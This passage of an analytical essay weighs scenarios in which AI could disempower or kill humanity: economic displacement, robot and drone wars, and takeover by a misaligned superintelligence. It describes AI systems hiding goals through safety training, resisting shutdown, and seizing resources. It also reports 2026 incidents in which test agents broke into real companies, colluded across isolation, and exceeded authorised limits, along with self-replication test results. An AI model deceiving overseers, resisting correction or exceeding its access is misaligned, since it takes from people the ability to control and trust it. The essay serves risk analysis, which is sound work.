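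That margin is large, but fast growth could use it up. Growiec and Prettner think output in a fully automated economy could eventually grow by 20% to 30% a year. If electricity use kept pace, it would increase fiftyfold in 15 to 21 years. More efficient machines and new energy sources that need little land would delay the land shortage.

### Ownership, taxes and transfers

Landowners would receive the rents that ruin tenants. In the last column of the table, a person with one hectare receives $50,000 a year, enough to feed five people. Shares in the companies that own the machines could protect people in the same way. Prices alone therefore threaten people who have only their labour to sell, who make up much of humanity but not all of it.

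Governments could protect the rest through taxes and transfers. At a fifth of a hectare each, 8.2 billion people need about 1.6 billion hectares, or roughly an eighth of the world's ice-free land. A very rich machine economy could spare that much. The difficulty is political, because whoever controls the land must be willing, or obliged, to give up the income they could earn by letting machines use it.

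Moravec accepted that taxes could support people "in high style", perhaps for a long time. Case reports that his model was the oil states of the Persian Gulf, where foreign workers do the work that robots would do. Citizens receive free education and lifelong health care, work in undemanding government jobs and retire early.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses oil-rich countries as a warning. It calls them rentier states, meaning that they live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. Their governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the social elite, and have less reason to listen to everyone else.

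The Gulf states have supported their citizens for decades without relying much on their taxes, which shows that a government can be generous to people whose taxes it does not need. But people run these states, and many of the officials and soldiers come from the population that receives the benefits. A fully automated state would not have those ties to its citizens.

### Economy, culture and state

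Kulveit and colleagues give the fullest modern account of displacement. They argue that societies serve human interests fairly well for two reasons. People deliberately steer institutions by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and institutions depend on people to do their work. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always been there. If AI ended it, institutions could drift away from human interests even while every AI system did exactly what its user asked.

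Labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for around 70%. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on human oversight to lose business to firms that let machines decide. They also expect people to stop investing in skills they think machines will acquire. In a simplified model they present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising pay would not show that workers were safe.

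Culture has so far depended on people to pass it on. An ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems that created and spread ideas among themselves would remove that limit. Kulveit and colleagues see an early sign of this in "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Conversations with Sydney spread online and entered the training data of later models, some of which could imitate it after a few lines of prompting. However, people did much of the spreading, and the harm was small.

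States need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army and police. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can refuse an order. Automated forces controlled by a government would remove that check, and AI surveillance could stop a revolt before it began. Elections might continue while politicians relied on machines to interpret the law and suggest changes to it.

These failures could reinforce one another. Companies enriched by AI could lobby against limits on its use. If the state supported people who had lost their wages, it would gain economic power over them just as it stopped needing them. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that he also knows of no good solution. He thinks humans would be unlikely to survive such a process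 for long.

Research reported in 2026 bears only on the beginning of this chain. In April, Growiec and Prettner wrote that AI's transformative economic effects were still to come, although armies already used AI to identify targets and steer drones. In August, Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) left open whether AI was really causing corporate lay-offs, and reported no conclusive evidence that AI systems replace human relationships in the long term.

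Kulveit and colleagues propose better measures, including AI's share of national income and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. A sharp rise in either would show that people were delegating more to AI, but not that they were unable to reverse this, much less that governments would let them starve.

### Whether people would resist

Jedlička objects mainly that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow or reverse the process. Workers have resisted machines before, as when the Luddites broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812 and English farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. AI threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. Hollywood's writers have already gone on strike for limits on its use.

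He also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union has stronger traditions of social protection and labour rights than the United States, while China's Communist Party can restrict technology that threatens its control. Fear of what AI might become could also provoke an upheaval that changes how AI develops, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

This makes a smooth slide into powerlessness less likely and weakens any forecast that treats disempowerment as inevitable, but it does not show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived and that today's protests are too small to halt AI's spread. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out. That delay would matter a great deal, because strikes and mutinies work only while employers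 and governments still need workers and soldiers.

### When lost influence becomes lost life

Chin describes how labour displacement could leave people unable to afford to survive. Critch and Tsimerman describe a similar scenario that ends in mass death. In it, robots become common from 2027, and many people come to regard them as friends. Some jurisdictions grant them legal rights, and in 2030 robots join the workforce as legal persons. They soon become the main producers and consumers, and then a majority of voters.

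Farming now earns less than covering the same land with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines. Food supplies shrink, and in some regions pollution that is harmless to machines poisons people. Protesters have neither money nor votes, and machines kill those who turn to violence. Most of the remaining humans die within a few years after farming stops worldwide.

The steps in this scenario matter more than the dates. Human legislators would have to grant robots property and votes, and keep doing so as the consequences became obvious. The robots would have to want fertile fields even though deserts offered better sunlight. Even then, the scenario would explain the deaths of most people, but not of everyone.

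People have starved because they could not afford food. Between two and three million died in the Bengal famine of 1943. The economist Amartya Sen argued that the supply of rice was only slightly below normal, and that the wartime economy had raised its price above what rural labourers could pay. Other scholars think the shortage was more serious. Even if three million died, about 19 in 20 Bengalis survived.

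Prices also have little effect on subsistence farmers who own their fields, since they do not need a wage to eat. To displace them, somebody would have to buy their land, tax them off it or drive them away, and then keep hungry people from returning, at which point displacement would no longer be peaceful. Loss of influence becomes fatal when people can neither make anyone feed them nor keep the land they need to feed themselves.

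Displacement would cause extinction only if it happened everywhere, including on islands and mountainsides of little use to machines. A single well-protected reserve could preserve the species, much as national parks preserve animals that have no economic power. An economy that no longer needed people could still kill them all by making the air, water or climate unfit for life across the planet.

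## The robot uprising: extinction by armed machines

The best-known story of extinction by machines is more violent than displacement. In it, robots turn on the people who built them.

The English writer Samuel Butler supplied the premise in 1863. In *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper, he argued that machines were evolving much faster than animals and would one day rule over people, and that people should destroy them all while they could. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. Čapek's robots are artificial workers made of flesh rather than metal. They revolt and kill everyone except one builder, then discover that they cannot make more robots, because the only instructions have been burned and the people who understood them are dead.

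In the film *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network called Skynet decides that all people are a threat, starts a nuclear war and sends machines to hunt the survivors. Daniel H. Wilson, who has a doctorate in robotics, wrote the novel *Robopocalypse* (2011), in which an AI called Archos takes over the world's domestic robots, cars and military machines. A human army marches on Archos's refuge in Alaska.

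Such stories usually assume that:

- the machines are conscious and resent how people treat them;
- robot bodies are already everywhere;
- people can fight back, and perhaps win.

An AI would not need consciousness or resentment to turn on humanity, since it might seek power only because power helps it reach some other goal. A capable attacker would wait until it could not lose, although a war that humans can win makes a better plot. The main practical difficulty would be the supply of robot bodies, as in Čapek's play, where the robots win the war but have no way to replace themselves.

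### Robots and autonomous weapons today

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimate how many robots the world makes and how quickly output is growing:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
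| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled robots | about 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |

Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026) puts humanoid shipments in 2025 at about 13,000, while the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) cites the market research firm IDC's figure of 18,000. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026. Over 60% of those went into entertainment, performance, research and the production of training data, 13% into manufacturing and 5% into warehouses and logistics. Denain and Rivière say that most of today's humanoids can't do much useful work.

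Armed machines are much further along, and most of them fly. The war in Ukraine created an industry in first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. The industry began in small workshops, and Denain and Rivière estimate that it now makes over 2 million drones a year. Ukraine's defence ministry said in March 2025 that it planned to buy about 4.5 million that year.

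Some weapons can also find and attack targets by themselves. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, who study military AI and global catastrophes, cite a 2017 survey that found 49 such systems in service. They also cite a 2021 United Nations report, which suggested that a Turkish Kargu-2 drone had attacked retreating soldiers in Libya without a human operator. In Ukraine, radio jamming has encouraged both sides to fit drones with software that steers them over the last stretch if the pilot loses contact. People still build, launch and repair these weapons.

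### What a robot army would need

Maas and colleagues report a cost estimate by the physicist Anthony Aguirre for "slaughterbots", tiny drones that each carry a small explosive charge. If each drone costs $100, half hit their targets, and delivery doubles the price, killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million. Extending the same arithmetic to 8.2 billion people gives 16.4 billion drones and a cost of $3.3 trillion, about a fifth more than the world's military spending in 2024. At the 2025 production rate for all kinds of drones, making that many would take about a thousand years.

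An attacker could use fewer machines by destroying power and water supplies and food transport, so that most people would die of hunger and disease. Finding the scattered survivors would then require a force that could operate everywhere for years.

Energy is one constraint on such a force. If a drone could fly 10 kilometres from its charger and back, each charging station would cover about 314 square kilometres. Covering the world's ice-free land would take more than 400,000 stations, all needing electricity and protection. Ground robots also need frequent charging. Unitree's G1, one of the best-selling humanoids, runs for about two hours on a charge. Human crews keep the power grid running, so an attack that brought down society would also cut off the robots' electricity.

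The tightest limit that Denain and Rivière find on humanoid production is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. If makers put every suitable reducer into humanoids, they could build about 500,000 robots a year. If each robot wore out after two years, that output would sustain a force of only a million, or one robot for every 8,200 people.

A robot force under central control needs radio links that an enemy can jam, along with satellites, cables and relay stations that somebody must maintain. Machines that make their own decisions avoid this problem but are harder to coordinate, and if they cannot share what they have found, they will waste effort searching places that others have already covered. Reaching people everywhere is harder still, because a machine built for warehouse floors would have to cope with rainforest, mountains and sea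 ice, and other machines would have to search ships, mines and submarines.

If machines could replace their losses without human help, they might eventually overcome all of these obstacles by adding chargers, designing better bodies and searching again. Otherwise, the force would shrink as batteries died and gears broke.

### The closure problem

Butler noticed in his novel *Erewhon* (1872) that machines already reproduce, in the sense that they make other machines, but only because people arrange it. Engineers call the task of removing the need for people and outside supplies the *closure problem*. A factory has closure if it can produce everything it needs to build a complete copy of itself.

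Freitas and Zachary (1981) examined the problem for a proposed lunar factory, drawing on a NASA summer study from the year before. Rockets would land a 100-ton "seed" on the Moon. Its robots would dig up lunar soil, a chemical plant would extract the useful elements, and other sections would turn them into parts and assemble the parts into machines. The factory would sit under a roof of solar cells and make its own weight in new equipment every year.

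Such a factory must achieve closure in matter, energy and information. It must be able to make every kind of part, in sufficient numbers and fast enough, and it must generate its own power and direct its own work. Every gap calls for another machine, which has parts of its own that something must make. Freitas and Zachary show when this regress ends. Let *r* be the average number of new parts that the factory must add in order to make one existing part. If *r* is 1 or more, the list never ends. If *r* is below 1, a design that starts with *n* parts settles at:

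Total parts = *n* ÷ (1 − *r*)

A design with 1,000 parts therefore grows to 10,000 if *r* is 0.9, and to 100,000 if *r* is 0.99.

Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had put achievable closure at 90% to 96%. Engineers call the parts a factory must still import "vitamin parts", because it needs only small amounts but cannot do without them. Freitas and Zachary's examples include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. At 96% closure by weight, a 100-ton factory would need 4 tons of imports to make its first copy. Ten doublings would take over 4,000 tons, and cutting off the shipments would halt the growth.

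Earth's industrial economy as a whole makes all its own machines, with billions of people working in it, but no single site comes close to doing so. The Dutch firm ASML, for example, is the only maker of the equipment that prints the most advanced chips, and it buys components from thousands of suppliers. A hostile AI would need much of an industrial economy, not just a robot factory hidden in a desert, though Freitas and Zachary say that nobody knows how small a self-sufficient economy could be.

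War also requires more complete automation than growth does. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. This holds only as long as the workers cooperate. If machines killed them, nobody would be left to do the remaining 5% of tasks, and the rest of production would stop when its stocks ran out.

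### How doubling time sets the timetable

Binder estimates how fast a fully automated economy could grow. He uses US government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017, and supposes that machines replace all labour and that the economy reinvests nearly everything it makes. Output would then double about once a year, or in somewhat under two years if construction time is included. He assumes an AI that can do human cognitive work, which he says does not yet exist. Growth would be slower at the start, with electricity generation taking about four years to double for the first time.

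Denain and Rivière consider the earlier stage, in which people still run the factories. They suppose robots suddenly become very useful at the end of 2027. Building a factory takes six to nine months in China at best, and usually two years or more in the West. They think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible.

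If yearly output starts at *P* and doubles every *D* years, the number of robots built after *t* years is:

Robots built = (*P* × *D* ÷ ln 2) × (2^(*t*/*D*) − 1)

The table shows how long it would take to build a billion robots if none wore out. It assumes that machines would need that many to run industry without people, which is somewhat more than the number of people who work in the world's mines, factories, utilities and building sites.

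| Doubling time | Starting from 16,000 a year (2025) | Starting from 10 million a year (the high end for 2030) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8 years | 3.6 years |
| 1 year | 15 years | 6 years |
| 2 years | 29 years | 10 years |

The top row extends the recent trend in humanoids, which Denain and Rivière consider unreliable because it starts from so few machines. With Binder's doubling times, reaching a billion robots would take six to ten years after 2030, even with a very high starting output. Multiplying the starting output by 625 removes only about nine doublings, so over a long build-up the doubling time matters more than the starting output.

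Machines can also increase their output by cooperating. If each of Freitas and Zachary's lunar factories built only its own replica, their formula gives an output of about 13 million tons a year after 18 years. If all the factories worked together on each new one, it would start contributing sooner, and they calculate that yearly output would pass 4 billion tons, roughly the industrial output of all humanity when they wrote.

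On all these timetables, a robot force would grow in plain sight for years while people built its factories and supplied its parts, so a surprise attack by a secretly built army is hard to believe. But people might build the army themselves. Binder expects automated industry to be enormously profitable and to decide military power, because if economies double yearly, a country two years ahead of its rival could produce four times as much.

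### Could drone swarms cause a global catastrophe?

Maas and colleagues ask whether swarms of autonomous weapons could kill at least a million people across several regions of the world. They think this is unlikely in the near term.

One barrier is that states already have other ways to kill on that scale. Aguirre's $40 million for 100,000 deaths is close to the estimated cost of a single North Korean nuclear warhead, $18 million to $53 million. Size is also a barrier, because insect-sized drones could be numerous but would lack the power, range and payload to do much more than reconnaissance, while larger drones are harder to make in huge numbers. Maas and colleagues cite a 2019 forecast that the world would buy only 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. A terrorist group would also struggle to prepare such an attack in secret.

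They accept that determined states could overcome some of these limits, and the war in Ukraine has since shown how quickly this can happen. Workshops making 2 million FPV drones a year produce 2,000 in about nine hours, though the comparison is loose because FPV drones are smaller and simpler than the aircraft in the forecast. On Aguirre's assumptions, 2 million drones would be enough to kill a million people, so the supply barrier looks much weaker than it did.

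Battlefield experience also casts doubt on those assumptions. The war has used up millions of drones without killing a million people, because soldiers jam them, shoot them down and hide. Unprepared civilians would be easier targets, at least at first, but even a million deaths would be far short of extinction. Alexey Turchin, a researcher whom Maas and colleagues cite, thinks drone swarms could contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a world war but would be unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

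### A war that nobody can call off

Critch and Tsimerman describe a drone war that begins with government decisions and gets much closer to extinction. Robots take over mining, farming and manufacturing, so countries trade less and have less to lose by fighting. Governments replace soldiers with drones, which they present as a way to save lives. Each fleet grows to tens of millions of drones, too many for people to direct, and AI systems take command.

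Leaders then program "red lines" into the fleets, partly to look tough in negotiations. A drone fleet that detects a violation attacks at once. The counterattack crosses one of the other side's red lines and sets off a larger response. Leaders who want to stop the fighting find it technically difficult and politically humiliating. The machines keep fighting as their countries' populations die, and the conflict grows into a global war that kills almost everyone.

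Every weapon in this scenario does what its owners programmed it to do, so the robots don't have to be conscious or rebel. Automated systems have already driven one another to extremes in finance. In May 2010, trading programs helped push US share prices down by about 9% before they recovered. A five-second pause on a Chicago exchange helped stop the fall. Two countries at war have no comparable authority to impose a pause, so they would have to agree on one in advance.

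The later steps are harder to accept. Fleets programmed to defend borders would have to attack civilians on an enormous scale, and the war would have to spread to countries that had no part in it. Both sides' factories would also have to maintain closure and keep up supplies while being bombed.

In another of their scenarios, robotics companies have self-sustaining mines and factories by 2029 and end up at war with governments. Even with that advantage, most of humanity dies from a lethal pathogen that one company releases by drone, not from attacks by armed robots.

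## Takeover by an AI that plans better than people

An AI that planned well could do useful work while people built data centres, automated factories and robots for their own reasons, then turn against people once it no longer needed them. It would not need to build a robot army in secret. Some researchers who regard the robot uprising as a film plot take this kind of takeover very seriously.

*The Problem*, a position statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares such an AI to the chess program Stockfish, which captures pieces because that helps it win and has no feelings about its opponent. MIRI's researchers fear an AI that pursues an unintended goal just as relentlessly in the real world.

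### From a wrong goal to control of the world

The argument has five steps:

1. Companies build a superintelligence, an AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including strategy and research.
2. The AI is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its makers intended.
3. Those goals give it reasons to gain resources and avoid correction.
4. People fail to notice in time, or cannot stop it.
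5. It has, or acquires, the physical means to overpower them.

The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine able to improve its own design would become better at improving it, and that its intelligence might then grow explosively. MIRI point to the board game Go, in which programs went from never beating a professional to never losing to one within a year. They imagine a superintelligence as at least the equal of a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people, and so do nearly 200 years of thinking every week. But a chemist has to wait for a reaction to finish, whereas a program can play millions of practice games of Go quickly. MIRI concede that experiments would slow the AI down, but expect it to find ways to need fewer of them.

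Explanations of why such an AI would have the wrong goals have changed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the argument to a wide audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs a version from Bostrom and others that starts from how hard it is to say exactly what we want. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then could not eat. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI now think the problem is more basic, because developers cannot reliably give an AI any chosen goal, even a badly worded one. Developers train an AI by rewarding its behaviour, and they have to guess what drives that behaviour.

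AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* compares AI training to human evolution, which favoured people who passed on their genes but left them with cravings that only roughly served that end. A taste for sweetness led our ancestors to eat ripe fruit, but it also led people to invent sucralose, which is sweet and gives almost no nourishment. Similarly, an AI trained to make people express approval might, given more power, drug them so that they expressed happiness, or it might prefer something as remote from human welfare as sucralose is from sugar. The analogy is suggestive, but it also gives some reason for hope. Most parents still care for their children, so even a crude process can produce some of the behaviour it selects for, and developers can inspect and retrain an AI in ways that evolution could not.

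The third step depends on *instrumental goals*, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve other goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro described them in 2008, and Bostrom developed the idea. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and an AI cannot reach its goal if somebody switches it off or gives it a different one. It therefore has a reason to resist both, even if it does not fear death. Sienicki and Sienicki add that whether such reasons arise depends on the system and its constraints. For example, an AI whose only aim was to finish a spreadsheet by noon would gain little from acquiring more resources.

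A misaligned AI that understood its position would behave well until it was sure of winning. MIRI therefore put little trust in testing, since an AI that cannot seize power during a test may act differently when it can. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a paper by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, showed that standard safety training can fail to remove a harmful behaviour that a model has learned to hide. The researchers had deliberately trained the model to behave this way, so the experiment does not show how often concealment arises by itself.

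The physical means are the vaguest part of the argument. Chin complains that writers mostly describe extinction by AI without giving a concrete path from today's systems to the catastrophe. MIRI reply that a weaker player cannot predict a stronger one's moves, but they expect an AI to favour tiny machines or engineered microorganisms, which could multiply and attack much faster than anything of human size. They think Earth could become uninhabitable within months. Ordinary factories could not expand fast enough for that, since even Binder's fully automated economy doubles only about once a year. A takeover without such replicators remains possible, but it would be slower and give people longer to notice.

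### Two stories that end in extinction

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building superintelligence would kill everyone. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book Review* explains that the claim applies to anyone who builds it under roughly present conditions with roughly current techniques. Mowshowitz agrees, except that he would put "probably" before "dies" in the title.

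The book includes a story about a fictional company, Galvanic, and its AI, Sable. The Spectator's reviewer, who found the book's argument urgent but poorly developed, writes in *The end is nigh* that Sable kills off humanity with an engineered form of cancer, starting with AI researchers. The publisher calls this "one possible extinction scenario". Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know what method an AI would use, so showing that one particular plot would fail does not refute them, and a vivid plot adds no evidence for their argument.

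*AI 2027* (2025), by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain whose AIs do more and more of its research. The company's researchers catch their latest AI lying about work that could expose its misalignment, and the news leaks. The evidence is frightening but inconclusive, and China is only a few months behind. The story has two endings. In one, the company goes back to a weaker model, and in the other it races ahead.

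In the race ending, the American and Chinese AIs produce a joint successor, Consensus-1, which covers prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels. By mid-2030 the remaining people are in its way, so it kills most of them within hours with engineered diseases and sends drones to hunt down survivors in bunkers and submarines. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin objects that the scenario gives only one side the benefits of advanced AI. He argues that people with their own AI tools could build much better defences against disease, and he thinks the biological attack would be far from certain to succeed.

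The date in the title has caused some confusion. Kokotajlo and his colleagues presented their story as one of many possible futures, and they have revised their forecasts several times since. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, forecasts the arrival of the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) again moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier. These revisions concern how soon AI will automate programming, and they have little bearing on whether an AI would then seize power or kill anyone.

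### Would an AI in control kill everyone?

An AI takeover would disempower humans, but it would not necessarily kill them all. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* states that the case for extinction also requires a wide range of goals to favour strategies that kill all humans. It is not enough that resources are useful for most goals.

One reason an AI might kill people is that it could use the matter and energy they live on. Nate Soares recalls in *But why would the AI kill us?*, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of the living world yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same spot. Published estimates of the mass of living things give a similar answer. Everything alive holds roughly 2 × 10²² joules, as much as the sunlight that reaches the world's land in about eight days. An AI that burned the whole biosphere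 would therefore gain about a week's worth of sunlight, so fuel is a poor motive for one with a long future ahead of it.

Side effects are a more plausible cause of death. An AI that expanded its industry as fast as possible could ruin the climate, or build so many solar collectors in space that Earth froze, and it would have no reason to stop if it cared about nothing that people need. In a reply to Soares's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he thinks this kind of damage matters much more than the energy the AI could get from the biosphere.

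Soares's other reason is that people who had built one superintelligence might build a second that could rival it, and killing them would be easier than watching them forever. Christiano answers that a very powerful AI could guard against humanity with less than a trillionth of its resources, although a weak one might find killing most people the easiest way to win. If he is right, a weaker AI would have more reason to kill billions of people but would be less able to find and kill the last few thousand.

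In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated that the expansion of the universe carries about one part in 5 billion of the reachable galaxies out of range each year. At that rate, a month's delay would put about one part in 60 billion of those galaxies out of the AI's reach, a loss that even a very faint preference for keeping people alive could outweigh.

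Christiano expects most minds to have some such preference. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and humanity spends far more than that on goals such as protecting animals it has no use for. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky argues that an AI would not leave Earth its sunlight just because the amount is small. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. The same share of a $200 billion fortune is about $90, and billionaires do not give $90 to everyone who would like it. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expects it to satisfy that preference by building a substitute it liked better.

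Trade could also protect people, if they had something the AI wanted. Both sides can gain from trade through comparative advantage, but as MIRI point out, this offers no protection when one side would gain more by taking everything. When cars replaced horses, people sent many of the horses to slaughter. A threat to fight back would deter the AI only in proportion to what it would lose in the fight, which for a superintelligence might be almost nothing. Greenblatt also considers trade with others, such as aliens who might later reward the AI for having spared us. Soares finds that possibility plausible, though it is not really the kind of survival most people have in mind.

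Greenblatt's estimates, all on the assumption that misaligned AIs have taken over, are as follows:

| Cause of death | Chance that it kills everyone |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| A wish to kill people, or to change them beyond recognition | 4% |
| The takeover itself, or holding on to power afterwards (if expansion has not already killed everyone) | 5% |

If the causes are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes human extinction is 1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 22%. Greenblatt rounds the total to 25%. He expects about 35% of people to die if the species survives, which brings the overall expected death toll to roughly half of humanity. His definition of extinction is slightly broader than usual, because he counts people as dead if an AI rewires them into someone else against their will.

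Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative subject, and the result depends heavily on one guess. He gives an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a slight motive to spare people, and about a 70% chance that it would have such a motive and that the motive would be enough. One reader accepted the structure of the argument but could not put the chance of any such motive above 10% to 15%. Replacing the 85% with 12% lowers the 70% to about 10%. No experiment has yet shown which guess is closer, but Greenblatt's reasoning shows that an AI takeover would not necessarily lead to human extinction.

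Competition between AIs would make sparing people riskier for them. A single AI in control could accept a month's delay, but one in a race might lose everything by falling a few days behind. Christiano thinks this is the most likely way for humanity to die after a takeover. The danger has become more relevant since the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, in which OpenBrain dominates the American industry. The group's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) has two strong competitors only a month behind the leader, because that looked more like the real industry at the start of 2026.

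### What AI agents had done by late 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. The agents were taking a test of their hacking skills and had no permission to attack a real company. In August, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

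This is evidence for the third step of the takeover argument, because the agents broke in without being told to, as a means to something else. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. That aim was limited to the test and was far from a plan to escape human control for good.

The incident also bears on whether people would notice. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI's own *Incident Technical Report* dates its discovery that its agents were probably responsible to 20 July, a week after the attack ended. That is a long time for a company not to know what its agents have done. However, OpenAI could still contain the agents, and they could not survive without the computers that people ran for them.

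Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had also breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported. In September the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) described tests of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a fully simulated environment. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model carried out attacks that nobody had requested, on targets outside its limits, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had switched off OpenAI's protective filters, so the rate describes the model's own tendencies rather than the behaviour of the product customers use. The more capable model exceeded its limits more often in these tests, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

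An AI that could copy itself to other computers would be harder to switch off. AISI's *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025) breaks this skill into 20 kinds of task, including obtaining computing power and keeping a copy running. In 15 of them, the best model was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts. It struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last, and Black and colleagues concluded that the models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication. Those models are now well over a year old, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) reports a 60% success rate on its self-replication tests, up from 5% in 2023. These tests cover only the copying of software, not of the hardware it runs on.

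The developers' own ratings are consistent with the tests. On 1 September OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest rating for cyber risk, "Critical", which none of its models had received before. Later that month Reuters reported that the company had shelved the planned release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Companies have an incentive to rate their own products leniently, so a bad rating is more believable than a good one. But a rating for hacking measures a capability, not whether the AI has lasting goals of its own or could keep an industrial economy running after people were gone.

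### Objections and replies

Some critics expect a superintelligence to be too wise to kill us. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, doubts that such a system would be indifferent to human values. Bostrom answers with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. An AI could understand that people regard killing as wrong without sharing that view, much as a historian can understand a religion without believing in it. The thesis shows only that an intelligent but indifferent AI is possible. How likely developers are to produce one depends on what goals training gives an AI.

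In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether greater intelligence would give an AI power. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly and regulators restrict its use where mistakes are dangerous. An AI would have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. MIRI answers that a patient, misaligned AI would pass those trials too. The Hugging Face attack exposes another weakness in the argument, since the agents gained access that no one had given them. The argument is still strong against predictions of a takeover within months. Slow adoption would leave an AI with fewer machines to seize and give people more years to catch its mistakes.

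The complaint in the title of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, could be made about that exchange. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists the paper among the critiques of Yudkowsky and Soares. If an AI's bad behaviour confirms their theory and its good behaviour may be a trick, it is hard to see what would count against the theory. MIRI accept that the decisive test could happen only once. They do predict that early systems will attempt deception and do it badly, which researchers can check. AI systems' lies and break-ins in recent years fit that prediction reasonably well, but they also fit the more ordinary theory that training a system to score highly teaches it to cheat.

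Swoboda and colleagues examine three more arguments that are common in the press. According to the *distraction argument*, talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as biased algorithms and false information, and helps technology companies attract investment and avoid regulation. They find little evidence for this. Investment in generative AI grew about eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks, which would be surprising if concern about distant dangers were crowding out concern about present ones. They accept that some trade-offs are real. But the argument is about where people should direct their attention, and the risk could be large even if discussing it did harm.

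According to the *argument from human frailty*, AI is dangerous only when combined with human carelessness, ignorance or malice, so people should work on those failings and worry less about superintelligence. The incidents of 2026 give the argument some support, because better isolation might have prevented several of them. Swoboda and colleagues reply that if "frailty" covers every decision that leads to harm, the claim is true of all technology and therefore uninformative. A narrower definition may leave out some dangers, such as separate teams making reasonable advances that are dangerous only in combination. Accepting the argument would also mean neglecting extreme scenarios, which people need to study to learn which failings matter most.

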